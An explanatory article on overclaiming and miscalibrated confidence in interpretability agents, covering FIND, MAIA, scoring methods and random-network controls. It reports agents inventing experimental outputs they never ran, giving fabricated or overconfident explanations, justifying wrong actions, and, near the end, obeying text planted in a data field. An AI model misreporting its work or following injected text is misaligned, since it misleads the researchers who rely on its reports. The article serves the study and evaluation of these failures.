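# Overclaiming and miscalibrated confidence in explanations produced by interpretability agents

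## Interpretability agents and the ways a claim can exceed its evidence

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another neural network and explains in words what some part of that network does. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, a research field that tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside trained networks. Those algorithms come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs are good enough, so anyone who wants to know how the network produces those outputs has to investigate it afterwards.

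Specialists used to do that investigation slowly by hand. Agents can now do much of it, and Tan (2025) argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that getting agents to run experiments had already become easier than reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it. Overclaiming is a large part of this trust problem. An agent overclaims when its explanation is more specific, more general or more certain than its experiments support, or when it reports work or results that did not occur.

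### The parts that agents explain

A neuron is the smallest part of a network that researchers usually try to explain. It takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network, applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a single number, called its activation.

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this store as a shared memory, since each layer reads from it and adds to it without erasing what was there. Attention heads move information between positions. One part of a head determines which earlier positions it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and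 later repeats "Aunt", one well-studied type of head matches the second "Aunt" to the first and retrieves "Sally". The MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons, then transform the information at each position.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This is called superposition. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in the network's activations (particular weighted combinations of neurons) that they treat as units of meaning. They usually find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large set.

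A component is the part of a model being explained, such as a neuron, an attention head or an MLP layer. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six circuits, including the best-known example, which completes sentences that stop just before a name. One such sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", which the language model GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Some attention heads in the circuit detect that "John" occurs twice, others direct attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

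### From observation to explanation

Earlier automated methods worked in a single pass. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes the version that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. A language model reads the 20 text excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short explanation. Another model uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on further text, and the explanation is graded by how well the predictions track the real values. An automatic grading procedure like this is called a scorer. The explaining model never chooses its own inputs, so it cannot use them to test a hypothesis.

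HyVE, the agent that Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built for *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, explains a circuit one component at a time. It first writes and runs code to observe the component, for instance to see which tokens an attention head draws on. From these observations it forms a hypothesis about the component's role. It then plans an experiment, states in advance which results would support or refute the hypothesis, runs the experiment, and gives a verdict. If the hypothesis is refuted, the agent proposes another, taking into account what it has already ruled out. After examining all the components, it describes their roles and the task that the whole circuit performs.

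The experiment in this loop should be a causal intervention, which changes the component's activity and measures the effect on the network's output. In activation patching, a common form of intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one prompt, replaces the component's output with the output it gave on a different prompt, and checks whether the prediction changes. Observation alone is weaker evidence, because a head may attend to "Mary" every time even though the final prediction does not depend on that head at all.

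Haklay and colleagues print part of a run as an example of this loop. Their agent was studying one of the heads that copies names. From a set of ready-made observations, it noticed that the head put most of its attention on the person who was not the giver. In a sentence where Gregory was the giver, for example, 0.81 of the attention went to "Joseph". The agent wrote down five hypotheses that would fit, including that the head identifies recipients and that it merely favours names near the start of the sentence. To distinguish between them, it designed tests with new verbs, with the two names swapped and with three people instead of two, as well as a patching experiment. The run ends when the agent asks for no more experiments and writes a final hypothesis. Across all their tasks, the agent averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

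Overclaiming mostly happens at that last step, because the final explanation is free text and nothing in the loop ensures that it matches the results. The instructions can also encourage it somewhat. Haklay and colleagues asked for a "unified hypothesis" that covers most of the prompts, though they also told the agent to address exceptions and to separate correlation from causation. HyVE gets three attempts per component. If none of its hypotheses survives, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation.

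### Planted ground truth

Ordinary trained networks don't come with a known correct explanation to check an automated one against. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason why evaluation of automated explanations had stayed limited and improvised. Published explanations by human experts can serve as a substitute, but they may be incomplete, and they may appear in a language model's training data. The alternative is planted ground truth, which means building the test system so that its designers know the correct explanation beforehand.

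FIND tests interpretability agents on more than 2,000 artificial functions. The agent feeds inputs to a function, reads the outputs, and has to describe the rule. Some functions do arithmetic or edit strings of letters. In others, a language model simulates a network component by following a hidden instruction, such as to return the capital of any country the agent names. FIND also corrupts some functions on part of their inputs. For example, the capital-city function returns "undefined" for countries in Asia.

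Khan and colleagues use actual transformers with planted mechanisms. Their test circuits come from InterpBench, whose makers compile short programs into transformers, then retrain each transformer until its weights resemble those of a naturally trained network while each component keeps its assigned function. Every component can then be traced back to a variable in the program. The annotators wrote reference descriptions for 163 components in 84 circuits. With these descriptions, an explanation can count as partially correct if it captures the component's main role but gets some of the mechanism wrong.

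Planted systems are smaller, tidier and more algorithmic than most of what happens in a large language model, so an agent's error rate on them does not carry over directly. But researchers can tell when an explanation of a planted system is wrong, however fluent it is, which is often impossible with natural networks.

### Four faults in one example

For example, an invented function of the FIND type takes the name of a chemical element and returns its symbol, such as "Fe" for iron, but returns "undefined" for the seven elements in the noble-gas column. This exception covers about 6% of the 118 elements. An agent tries 14 elements, including iron, gold and sodium, and gets the correct symbol each time. None of the 14 is a noble gas.

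If the agent writes that the function returns the symbol of every element, its claim is too general. To be accurate, it would have to write that the function returned the right symbol for the 14 elements it tested, and that it did not check the other 104.

A claim can also be too specific. Suppose the agent adds that the function finds each symbol by looking up the atomic number first. The 14 results can't confirm or rule this out, because a function that matched names directly to symbols would have produced the same outputs. A claim is also too specific if it includes an untested restriction, as when an agent tries only metals and concludes that the function works only on metals. The same sentence can be too general about which inputs a function handles and too specific about how it works.

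The certainty of a claim is separate from its content. "The function probably returns the symbol of every element" and "the experiments prove that the function returns the symbol of every element" describe the same behavior, but "prove" expresses far more certainty than 14 trials can support. An agent can correct a claim that is too certain without changing the behavior it describes, but correcting one that is too general or too specific requires dropping part of the claim or running more tests.

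Misreporting is giving a false account of the experiments. The agent might write that it tested 40 elements when it tested 14, or it might try neon, receive "undefined", and report that every test gave the expected symbol. Omitting a null result, one that shows no effect or no support for the hypothesis, can mislead a reader in the same way if the explanation depends on it. A reader needs the transcript, the full record of the agent's actions and results, to catch a misreport. Checking the explanation against the planted answer won't reveal one, because an agent could describe the function perfectly and still invent its experiments.

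A claim is wrong if it doesn't match the function, and overconfident if the agent states it with more confidence than its evidence supports. Suppose the agent had said it was 60% confident that the function has no exceptions. The claim would be wrong, but 60% may have been reasonable after 14 tests that found no exceptions. An agent that tested only iron and gold on a function with no exceptions, and said it was certain, would be right but overconfident. It would still get full marks if its claim were checked only against the planted ground truth.

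### The price of detail and the reach of a few tests

Each detail in an explanation is another chance to be wrong. If an explanation makes five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten such claims, it falls to about 35%. For all five to have a 90% chance of being true, each would need to be about 98% likely to be true.

In practice, sub-claims about one component are seldom independent, because they rest on the same experiments and tend to be true or false together. If five such claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how their errors overlap. It is still below 90% unless the claims are always either all true or all false.

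The final explanation that Haklay and colleagues' agent gave for the name-copying head contains more than five claims. According to the agent, the head attends to the person who is not acting, promotes that person's name as the next word, prefers the first-mentioned candidate if there are several, carries structural information rather than the name's identity, and does not work for non-human entities such as companies. The agent also remarked that the specialization "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its tools could test. A reader who confirms the gist has learned little about whether the other claims are true.

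The other limit is the number of tests. Suppose a function misbehaves on some share π of its inputs, and the agent draws n inputs at random. The chance that it sees no exception is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work through this calculation for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. Setting the chance equal to 5% and solving for π gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

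π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 14 tests this comes to about 19%. An agent that has seen 14 correct results and no failures can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a function that fails on a fifth of its inputs, but not one that fails on a tenth. It would need 59 tests without a failure to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Doctors often estimate the limit as 3/n, where n is the number of tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restricts this shortcut to samples larger than 30, and for 14 tests it gives 21%, which is slightly too high.

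In the example of the elements, an agent that picked 14 at random would miss all seven noble gases about 40% of the time. So an agent can make this error without being careless, if its sample happens to miss them and its conclusion doesn't allow for that possibility.

The formula assumes random draws, but agents choose their inputs, which can help a great deal or hurt. An agent that wonders whether the function treats whole columns of the periodic table alike will try one element from each column and find the exception within 18 tests. An agent that tries only familiar metals could run a thousand tests and never try a noble gas. The number of tool calls can also differ from the number of tests, because one call may cover several prompts, and those prompts may be near-copies of each other. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the tests could have exposed an exception to the claim.

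### Calibration, the Brier score and abstention

An agent's calibration can be measured once it attaches probabilities to many claims. The agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. One wrong claim at 90% doesn't show that an agent is overconfident, because about one in ten such claims should be wrong, but several wrong claims can. Suppose an agent gives 90% to each of ten independent claims and only six are right. If the 90% were accurate, six or fewer would be right only a little over 1% of the time.

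The standard way to turn this into a grade comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score meant to give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. In its now usual form for true-or-false claims, the Brier score is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version also counted the probability of the opposite outcome, so its scores are twice as large.) Some training methods for language models use the same score in their reward formulas.

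In the earlier example, six of the agent's ten claims were right. If the agent gave each claim 90% confidence, every right claim would contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and every wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average score of (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If it gave each claim 60%, every right claim would contribute 0.16 and every wrong one 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Lower is better, so the agent scores better at 60% even though its claims and mistakes are the same. Giving every claim 50% would score 0.25, which is also better than the score at 90%.

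There is a neat reason for these numbers. When an agent gives the same confidence c to all its claims and a share q of them is true, the Brier score works out as

(c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is 0.24 here, whatever confidence the agent states. The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. It is zero if the agent states 60% and 0.3² = 0.09 if it states 90%, which is the whole difference between the scores of 0.24 and 0.33. An agent that gives every claim the same confidence scores best when that confidence equals the share of claims that are true. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

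Brier was also clear that calibration is different from usefulness. The agent that gives every explanation 60% confidence is calibrated, but a reader with time to recheck four of its ten explanations can't use those scores to choose which four. An agent that gave 90% to the six right claims and 10% to the four wrong ones would have a Brier score of 0.01. To do that, it would have to tell its good explanations from its bad ones, which is harder than knowing its overall hit rate.

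All of this requires the agent to state probabilities. Final hypotheses in Haklay and colleagues' system had to meet eight requirements, none of which was to give a numerical confidence. Without one, a grader has to judge confidence from words such as "demonstrates" or "suggests", and people disagree about what a writer commits to by using them.

An agent can also abstain, or decline to give an explanation, when the evidence is inconclusive. Whether it should abstain depends on how the evaluation is scored. Suppose a right explanation earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong explanation loses k points. An agent with probability p of being right expects to gain p − k(1 − p) by answering, so it should answer only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). If a wrong answer loses three points, the agent should abstain when p is below 75%. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, as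 in any evaluation that only counts correct ones, it should always guess. An agent built to do well on such an evaluation will look overconfident for reasons that have little to do with how well it understands the evidence.

An agent can abstain on only part of an explanation. The agent with 14 correct symbols could report the pattern it saw, list the elements it tried, and make no claim about the noble gases until it has tested one.

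## Early agents that generalized from a few probes

The first two widely known interpretability agents often stated a broad rule after only a few tests. Overlapping teams at MIT built them in 2023 and 2024. One came with FIND, the benchmark of artificial functions, and the other, MAIA, studies neurons in vision models. Both predate agents like the one that Khan and colleagues built for circuits in language models, and they ran on models far weaker than today's, so their error rates are out of date. But the researchers published their prompts and sample runs, so readers can trace some of the errors to a cause.

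### Functions with planted exceptions

FIND has 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters and 275 on words. The numeric ones are mostly textbook functions such as lines, sine waves and square roots. Schwettmann and colleagues added random noise to 15% of them. For 15% they also replaced the outputs over part of the range, sometimes only 5 to 20 units long, with values unrelated to the rule. The string functions reverse, capitalize or replace letters, and 70% of them combine several such steps.

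The word functions use the language model Vicuna-13B. Of these, 200 return a number between 0 and 1 that is high for words related to a hidden concept, such as road transport, or to either of two concepts. The other 75 look up facts, such as the color of a gemstone. They consist of 25 lookups, each with a plain version and two versions that return "undefined" for certain inputs, such as red gemstones.

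The researchers ran agents on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama-2. For numbers and strings, the agent had to write both a description of the function and code that reproduced it. Numeric code passed if its squared error, relative to the size of the function's values, was below 0.1. To score a description, a second language model used it to pick which of three input-output examples came from the function. Guessing would give a score of 0.33. For the word functions, the researchers also gave GPT-4 ten example inputs, two of them related to the function, either in place of its own experiments or as a starting point for them.

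| Functions | What the score measures | Agent alone | Examples only | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 0.33 | – | – |
| Strings | Code | 0.23 | – | – |
| Strings | Description | 0.82 | – | – |
| Word concepts | Description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Word facts | Description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Overall, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, and the other models did worse. The two string rows cover the same functions, and Schwettmann and colleagues attribute part of the gap between them to the description test, which gives credit to vague or slightly wrong answers.

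The agents' choice of inputs was a large part of the problem. Without supplied words, they tended to start with ones like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds to spiders or to the *New York Times*. The GPT-4 agent averaged 4.1 rounds of queries per function. Giving it ten words raised its score on concepts from 0.56 to 0.89, and also letting it run experiments did not raise that score further.

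### Global rules and missed exceptions

On the fact lookups with exceptions, the agent missed the exception in almost all cases and described the function much as it described the version without one. Schwettmann and colleagues attributed this to limited sampling. Rott Shaham, who co-led the project, gave the same explanation to Gordon (2024) in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*. This is plausible for some functions, since an agent that tries ten countries at random will miss all twelve in South America about half the time.

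Other exceptions were too large to miss that way. One lookup returned "undefined" for every head of state who was a man, and another for every animal that lives on land. If the agent missed those too, either it overlooked the "undefined" outputs or Vicuna failed to produce them. Vicuna's answers on the fact lookups were about 91% accurate. The published results don't separate large exceptions from small ones, so it isn't clear how much of the failure more sampling would have fixed.

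The researchers warned the agents that the usual rule might not hold for some inputs. They asked each agent to describe that region if it existed, and otherwise to say where the rule applied. They gave no option for an agent to say it hadn't checked. The instructions also asked for a simple description that explains "most of the function behavior", and a global rule with an unmentioned exception meets that standard.

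Missing the exception had little effect on the agent's score, because only two of the ten test questions for each such function came from the altered region. The agent scored slightly higher on these functions than on the plain ones. When the researchers had GPT-4 compare descriptions directly, it rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same rule with South America excluded.

In one sample run, the GPT-4 agent made an error that more data could not have prevented. The function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 in a smooth step centered at x = 5.7. The agent queried every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs included 9.7 at 0, 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0, with some noise, and equals 0.7 everywhere above 0. Its own results at 5 and 6 contradict this, and the function has no noise. The agent cautioned that its code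 could be refined between −6 and 0, but the real function is flat there, so the caveat points to the wrong place. The code is still right over most of the range, and its relative error works out at less than 0.05, low enough to count as a success.

In a second sample run, the agent made a milder version of the same error. The hidden concept was road transport, but the agent answered "ground transportation vehicles", even though "train" had scored only 0.13, compared with 0.98 for "car".

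Worse, Llama-2 often invented function outputs. When asked to study a function that responds to journalism, it never ran the function. It reported values of 0.8 for "dog", 0.4 for "tree", 0.6 for "car" and 0.3 for "house", and concluded that the function responds to physical objects. The researchers tried several sets of instructions to stop this. The most effective set told the model to analyze only outputs that came from running the function, but the model still averaged only 1.4 rounds of queries.

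### MAIA and its synthetic neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to images. Its agent, MAIA, is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and writes short programs that call tools. One tool finds the 15 images in a large photo collection that activate a neuron most strongly, and others generate images from a text prompt or edit images. For each image, MAIA receives the neuron's activation and a copy of the image that highlights the region responsible.

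The researchers built 85 synthetic neurons so that they would know what each one responds to. They used object-detection software that looks for a named thing in an image, and took its confidence as the neuron's activation. Some neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Either-or neurons respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. Conditional neurons respond to one thing only if another is present, such as a dog when there is also a leash. An agent that stops testing early can easily misdescribe the last two kinds. If it tries only trucks, it will describe the truck-or-train neuron too narrowly, and if it never tries a dog without a leash, it will describe the conditional neuron too broadly.

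Online workers then saw the true label next to two descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description 73% of the time over one from MILAN, an earlier method that captions the images that most activate a neuron, without running experiments. Eight human experts used the same tools as MAIA to describe a quarter of the neurons, and the workers preferred MAIA's descriptions to theirs 53% of the time. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time.

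The 53% is best read as a tie. A quarter of the 85 neurons is about 21, and ten judges for each gives roughly 210 judgments. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 46% to 60%. The paper reports a margin of only 0.1 percentage points, which looks far too narrow for that sample. The figures also pool all three kinds of neuron, so they can't show whether MAIA tended to miss the second concept or the condition. A judge can also prefer a wrong description when the alternative is worse.

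On real neurons, the experts' descriptions still outperformed MAIA's in a more practical test, where participants read a description and picked which of four sets of images activated the neuron strongly. For the image classifier ResNet-152, they chose correctly 78.5% of the time with MAIA's descriptions and 85.5% with the experts'. For DINO, a vision transformer, the figures were 67% and 81%.

### Stopping at the first strong result

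Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. In their example of confirmation bias, MAIA generated one underwater image that activated the neuron more than any of the top photographs had. MAIA assumed that this image showed the neuron's function and, without further tests, gave a description specific to it. A broader description might have covered both the photographs and the new image.

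MAIA's instructions partly discouraged generalizing from a few probes and partly encouraged it. The researchers told it to answer only after confirming a hypothesis in multiple experiments, which it plainly hadn't done in this case. But they also asked for very specific descriptions, such as "dogs running on the grass" rather than "dog", and told it to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than before. That last rule discards a lot of evidence, because weak responses to images that should have activated the neuron are what refute a hypothesis.

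The experiment log may have made this worse. When new images activated the neuron less than the top photographs did, the log could display a reminder to keep experimenting, but one image above the threshold was enough to stop the reminder. MAIA also chose which results to log and could not use unlogged results in later experiments, so it could leave out a null result and continue without it. The researchers don't connect either feature to the underwater case, though both are consistent with it.

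MAIA had one safeguard against confirmation bias. It could prompt a fresh instance of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe the highlighted parts of the images or summarize what they had in common. This was an early use of a second model as a check, and the fresh instance couldn't favor a hypothesis it had never been shown. But the check was optional, and MAIA mostly used it when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated, rather than when a hypothesis seemed to be working, which is when confirmation bias does the most damage.

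A later vision agent, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), does a comparable check in every run. It generates images with and without the attribute it has settled on and compares their scores with its prediction. If they don't match, it goes back to testing, for up to ten rounds. The images without the attribute could have exposed the underwater mistake.

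### Correct reasoning from a failed edit

MAIA can also reach a false conclusion through sound reasoning, because its image tools don't always follow its instructions. Rott Shaham and colleagues show cases where an editing model fails to remove an object, removes the wrong one, or changes too much of the picture. The image generator sometimes attaches a property to the wrong object, and it handles negative prompts badly, such as "a flagpole without a flag".

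Suppose a neuron responds to bowties. MAIA generates an image of a dog wearing a bowtie and gets a high activation. It then prompts the image editor to replace the bowtie with a plain collar, but the editor leaves the bowtie in place and the activation stays the same. MAIA concludes that the bowtie doesn't matter, since replacing it should have lowered the activation if the neuron depended on it. The activations don't show whether the edit worked, so MAIA could report every number accurately and still be wrong. Someone has to look at the edited image to find the error. Repeating the test may not help much, since an editor that fails on one bowtie will probably fail on the next.

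The researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements rather than removals, which reduced but did not eliminate these failures. Switching to a better image generator, DALL-E 3, made MAIA's descriptions noticeably more predictive for two of the three vision models and slightly less so for DINO. Some of the uncertainty in such an agent's conclusions comes from its tools, so the agent would have to lower its confidence accordingly.

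Unreliable tools also make it harder to interpret a search that finds nothing. Rott Shaham and colleagues state that "absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence". This matters most when MAIA looks for biases in a classifier, because a report of no bias could falsely reassure people. A failed search is still some evidence of absence, and how much depends on how often the search detects biases that exist. If the chance of a bias is 50% beforehand, finding nothing lowers it only to 41% when the search detects 30% of existing biases, but to about 5% when it detects 95%. In one trial MAIA reported uniform behavior for the class "flagpole", but nobody had measured its detection rate, so readers can't tell how reassuring that report should be.

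### Confidence that nobody recorded

Neither evaluation asked the agents how confident they were. FIND collected descriptions and code, and MAIA returned a description and a short label. The results can show that a claim was wrong but not whether the agents were calibrated, so the 48% failure rate in FIND does not measure overconfidence.

The instructions also removed most of the signs of doubt that an agent might have shown anyway. Rott Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to give its final description only once it was confident, so every description implied the same certainty, including the underwater one. In another experiment, MAIA had to label neurons in a dog-breed classifier as "selective" for one breed or "spurious", and the researchers told it to lean towards "spurious" when unsure. The "spurious" label therefore covers both neurons that MAIA had shown to be unreliable and neurons it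 was unsure about. This default is sensible if the aim is to keep only reliable neurons, and the 22 that MAIA kept raised the classifier's accuracy from 73% to 84%.

The scoring also made no allowance for abstention. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with the newer GPT-4o on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, MAIA produced no description for about 10 neurons in one model and 20 in the other. The researchers reran it on those neurons until they had descriptions to score. The missing descriptions may have been due to crashes rather than uncertainty, but an agent that declined to answer for good reason would have been rerun too.

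## Plausible explanations of random networks and noise

An explainer that must always give a description will give one even when there is nothing to find. Researchers can test for this with a network whose weights are random, as they are before training. This network still turns text into activations, but it has learned nothing, so any explanation that says it has learned a concept is wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

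*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and random versions of Pythia, a family of language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Two of the random versions replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the other randomized them too. Another version used Pythia's weights from before training.

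They also built a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so no feature could respond consistently to a word such as "vegetables".

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature based on text that activated it. The same model then scored the explanations in a test called fuzzing. It read an explanation and an excerpt with some tokens marked, then judged whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

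For the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest model. Heap and colleagues also print individual scores for randomly chosen features of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. These 16 scores per version average out as follows:

| Version of the network | Average | Lowest | Highest |
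|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

The explainer described the noise features anyway. It explained one as prepositions and articles that bind phrases together, and for several others it listed almost every part of speech. Only one of its 16 explanations was that no pattern stood out, and that explanation scored 0.497, so the scorer gave no credit for it. Vague wording is a warning sign of noise, but not a reliable one. The explainer described one feature of the trained network as fragments of words, although the feature responded to the company name "Procter & Gamble" in all five printed examples.

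### How top examples produce a pattern

Explainers like this one work from a small and very unusual sample of text, the 10 or 20 excerpts in a large collection that activate the feature most strongly. A typical prompt, printed in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), calls for an answer that says what concept or pattern the feature detects and starts directly with the concept. The prompt includes no option to answer that there isn't one.

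Even if the ranking is pure noise, the top excerpts will often seem to share something, because there are so many things they could share. Suppose a theme, such as sport, appears in 10% of all excerpts. The chance that it appears in at least 6 of 20 random excerpts is about 1%. But if the explainer would accept any of 200 themes that are each this common, and they occur independently, the chance that at least one appears in 6 or more of the 20 is about 90%. Testing on new excerpts exposes the false pattern, because the theme will appear in only about 2 of the next 20. A score based on new excerpts should therefore be close to chance, as it was for the noise control.

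A random direction in a network that processes real text produces a more durable pattern. Excerpts with similar words have similar activations, so related text clusters at the top of the ranking. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured this with human annotators, in an experiment that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. The annotators found patterns in 80% of the top-example sets for the network's own coordinates and 82% of those for random directions. They found patterns in only 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences, so they weren't seeing patterns everywhere. The patterns also depended on the text collection, and one coordinate got three confident but incompatible descriptions from three collections.

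A random-network control can expose this, but new excerpts from the same collection can't, because the pattern exists in the text itself. The researcher reruns the whole pipeline on a network with random weights. If the explanations score equally well there, the score is no evidence that training created the features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a similar control to the autoencoder. They left the language model unchanged but forced the autoencoder's feature directions to stay close to their random starting values. Explanations of these features scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. When they instead fixed at random which inputs activate each feature, the results were much worse, though about 30% of features still scored above 0.7.

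### Structure that survives random weights

A high score on a random network need not be an error, because the network still preserves a lot of structure from its input. Suppose each input vector x is a sum of a few underlying features, so that x = Dz + noise, where z lists which features are present and the columns of D give their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

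The directions have changed but the list z has not, so a sparse autoencoder may still be able to recover it. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks can make such structure sparser and easier to recover. They leave open which effect explains their main result.

Some explanations of random networks are accurate. One feature responds to the word "vegetables", and its explanation, which names that word, scored 0.96. Another responds to the ampersand, and its explanation scored a perfect 1. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned a concept of vegetables. Heap and colleagues also distinguish between explaining a feature accurately and showing that the network has learned a concept, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

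They found a difference that doesn't show in the average scores. Features of the random networks mostly respond to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained network, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still have explanations that score well. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests another way to tell the networks apart. Features from a random GPT-2 also got high scores, but they didn't reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start.

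Other explanations of the random networks are plainly wrong but still scored well. One feature responds to the word "hand", which is part of "on the other hand" in three of the five printed examples. The explainer wrote that the feature refers to body parts or objects held in the hand, often implying direct human action, and this explanation scored 0.92. For another feature, all five examples share the letters "thel", mostly from the name Ethel. The explainer wrote that it refers to an organization or place where people gather, sometimes for children, and this explanation scored 0.94. That description is fabricated unless the explainer was given examples very different from the printed ones.

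High fuzzing scores for wrong explanations suggest that the scorer can succeed without relying on the wording. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested a rule that ignores the explanation and checks only whether the middle token of the excerpt is marked. On stored fuzzing data for GPT-2 small, the rule was right 98% of the time, against 84% for language-model scorers (weighting correct and incorrect markings equally). The language models rarely followed this cue in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, so it may not account for the "Ethel" score. Still, a high fuzzing score is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because the test can be passed without reading the explanation.

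### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 10,000 locations would flag about 500 even if there were nothing to find.

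Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. Their equivalent of the dead salmon is a version of the language model BERT with random weights. They gave it 300 film reviews and found activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove those weak correlations, but it can't remove effects that are large and come from the input text.

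For those they propose a test against random networks. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B random copies with the same architecture, and compares how well the resulting explanations fit. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the real network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below that threshold if none of them matches. The copies don't need retraining, so the test can take little compute even for large models.

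Méloux and colleagues tried this with probes, simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for positive and negative reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, the input embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the locations of named places. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the last trained layers did clearly better than random ones.

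This test measures how much the trained layers add, so a negative result doesn't mean that the information is absent. Words like "terrible", for example, reveal a reviewer's opinion before any layer has processed them. The choice of control also matters, and Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report which control they used, how uncertain the finding is, and which alternatives it leaves open.

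### An explainer that justified wrong actions

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (September 2026), Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran tested explanations of a very different system, a program they built to track German electricity demand and adjust generation. The program is an active inference agent, which means that it keeps an explicit probability estimate of the state of the world, updates it with each observation, and uses it to choose actions. The researchers could read these beliefs directly. At every step, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini the program's beliefs, latest reading, forecast and action, and the model wrote one sentence to explain the action.

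The researchers report three failure modes:

- **Missed corruption.** They added 600 megawatts to each demand reading for ten steps, which shifted the program's belief by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations from this period flagged anything unusual.
- **Justifying wrong actions.** GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 wrong actions, and Gemini justified 19 of 20. This is the source of the study's headline figure of 80–95%.
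- **Obeying planted text.** Attackers who could write to a data field next to the readings could influence the explanations. One attack, which extracts information from the prompt, worked on all three models.

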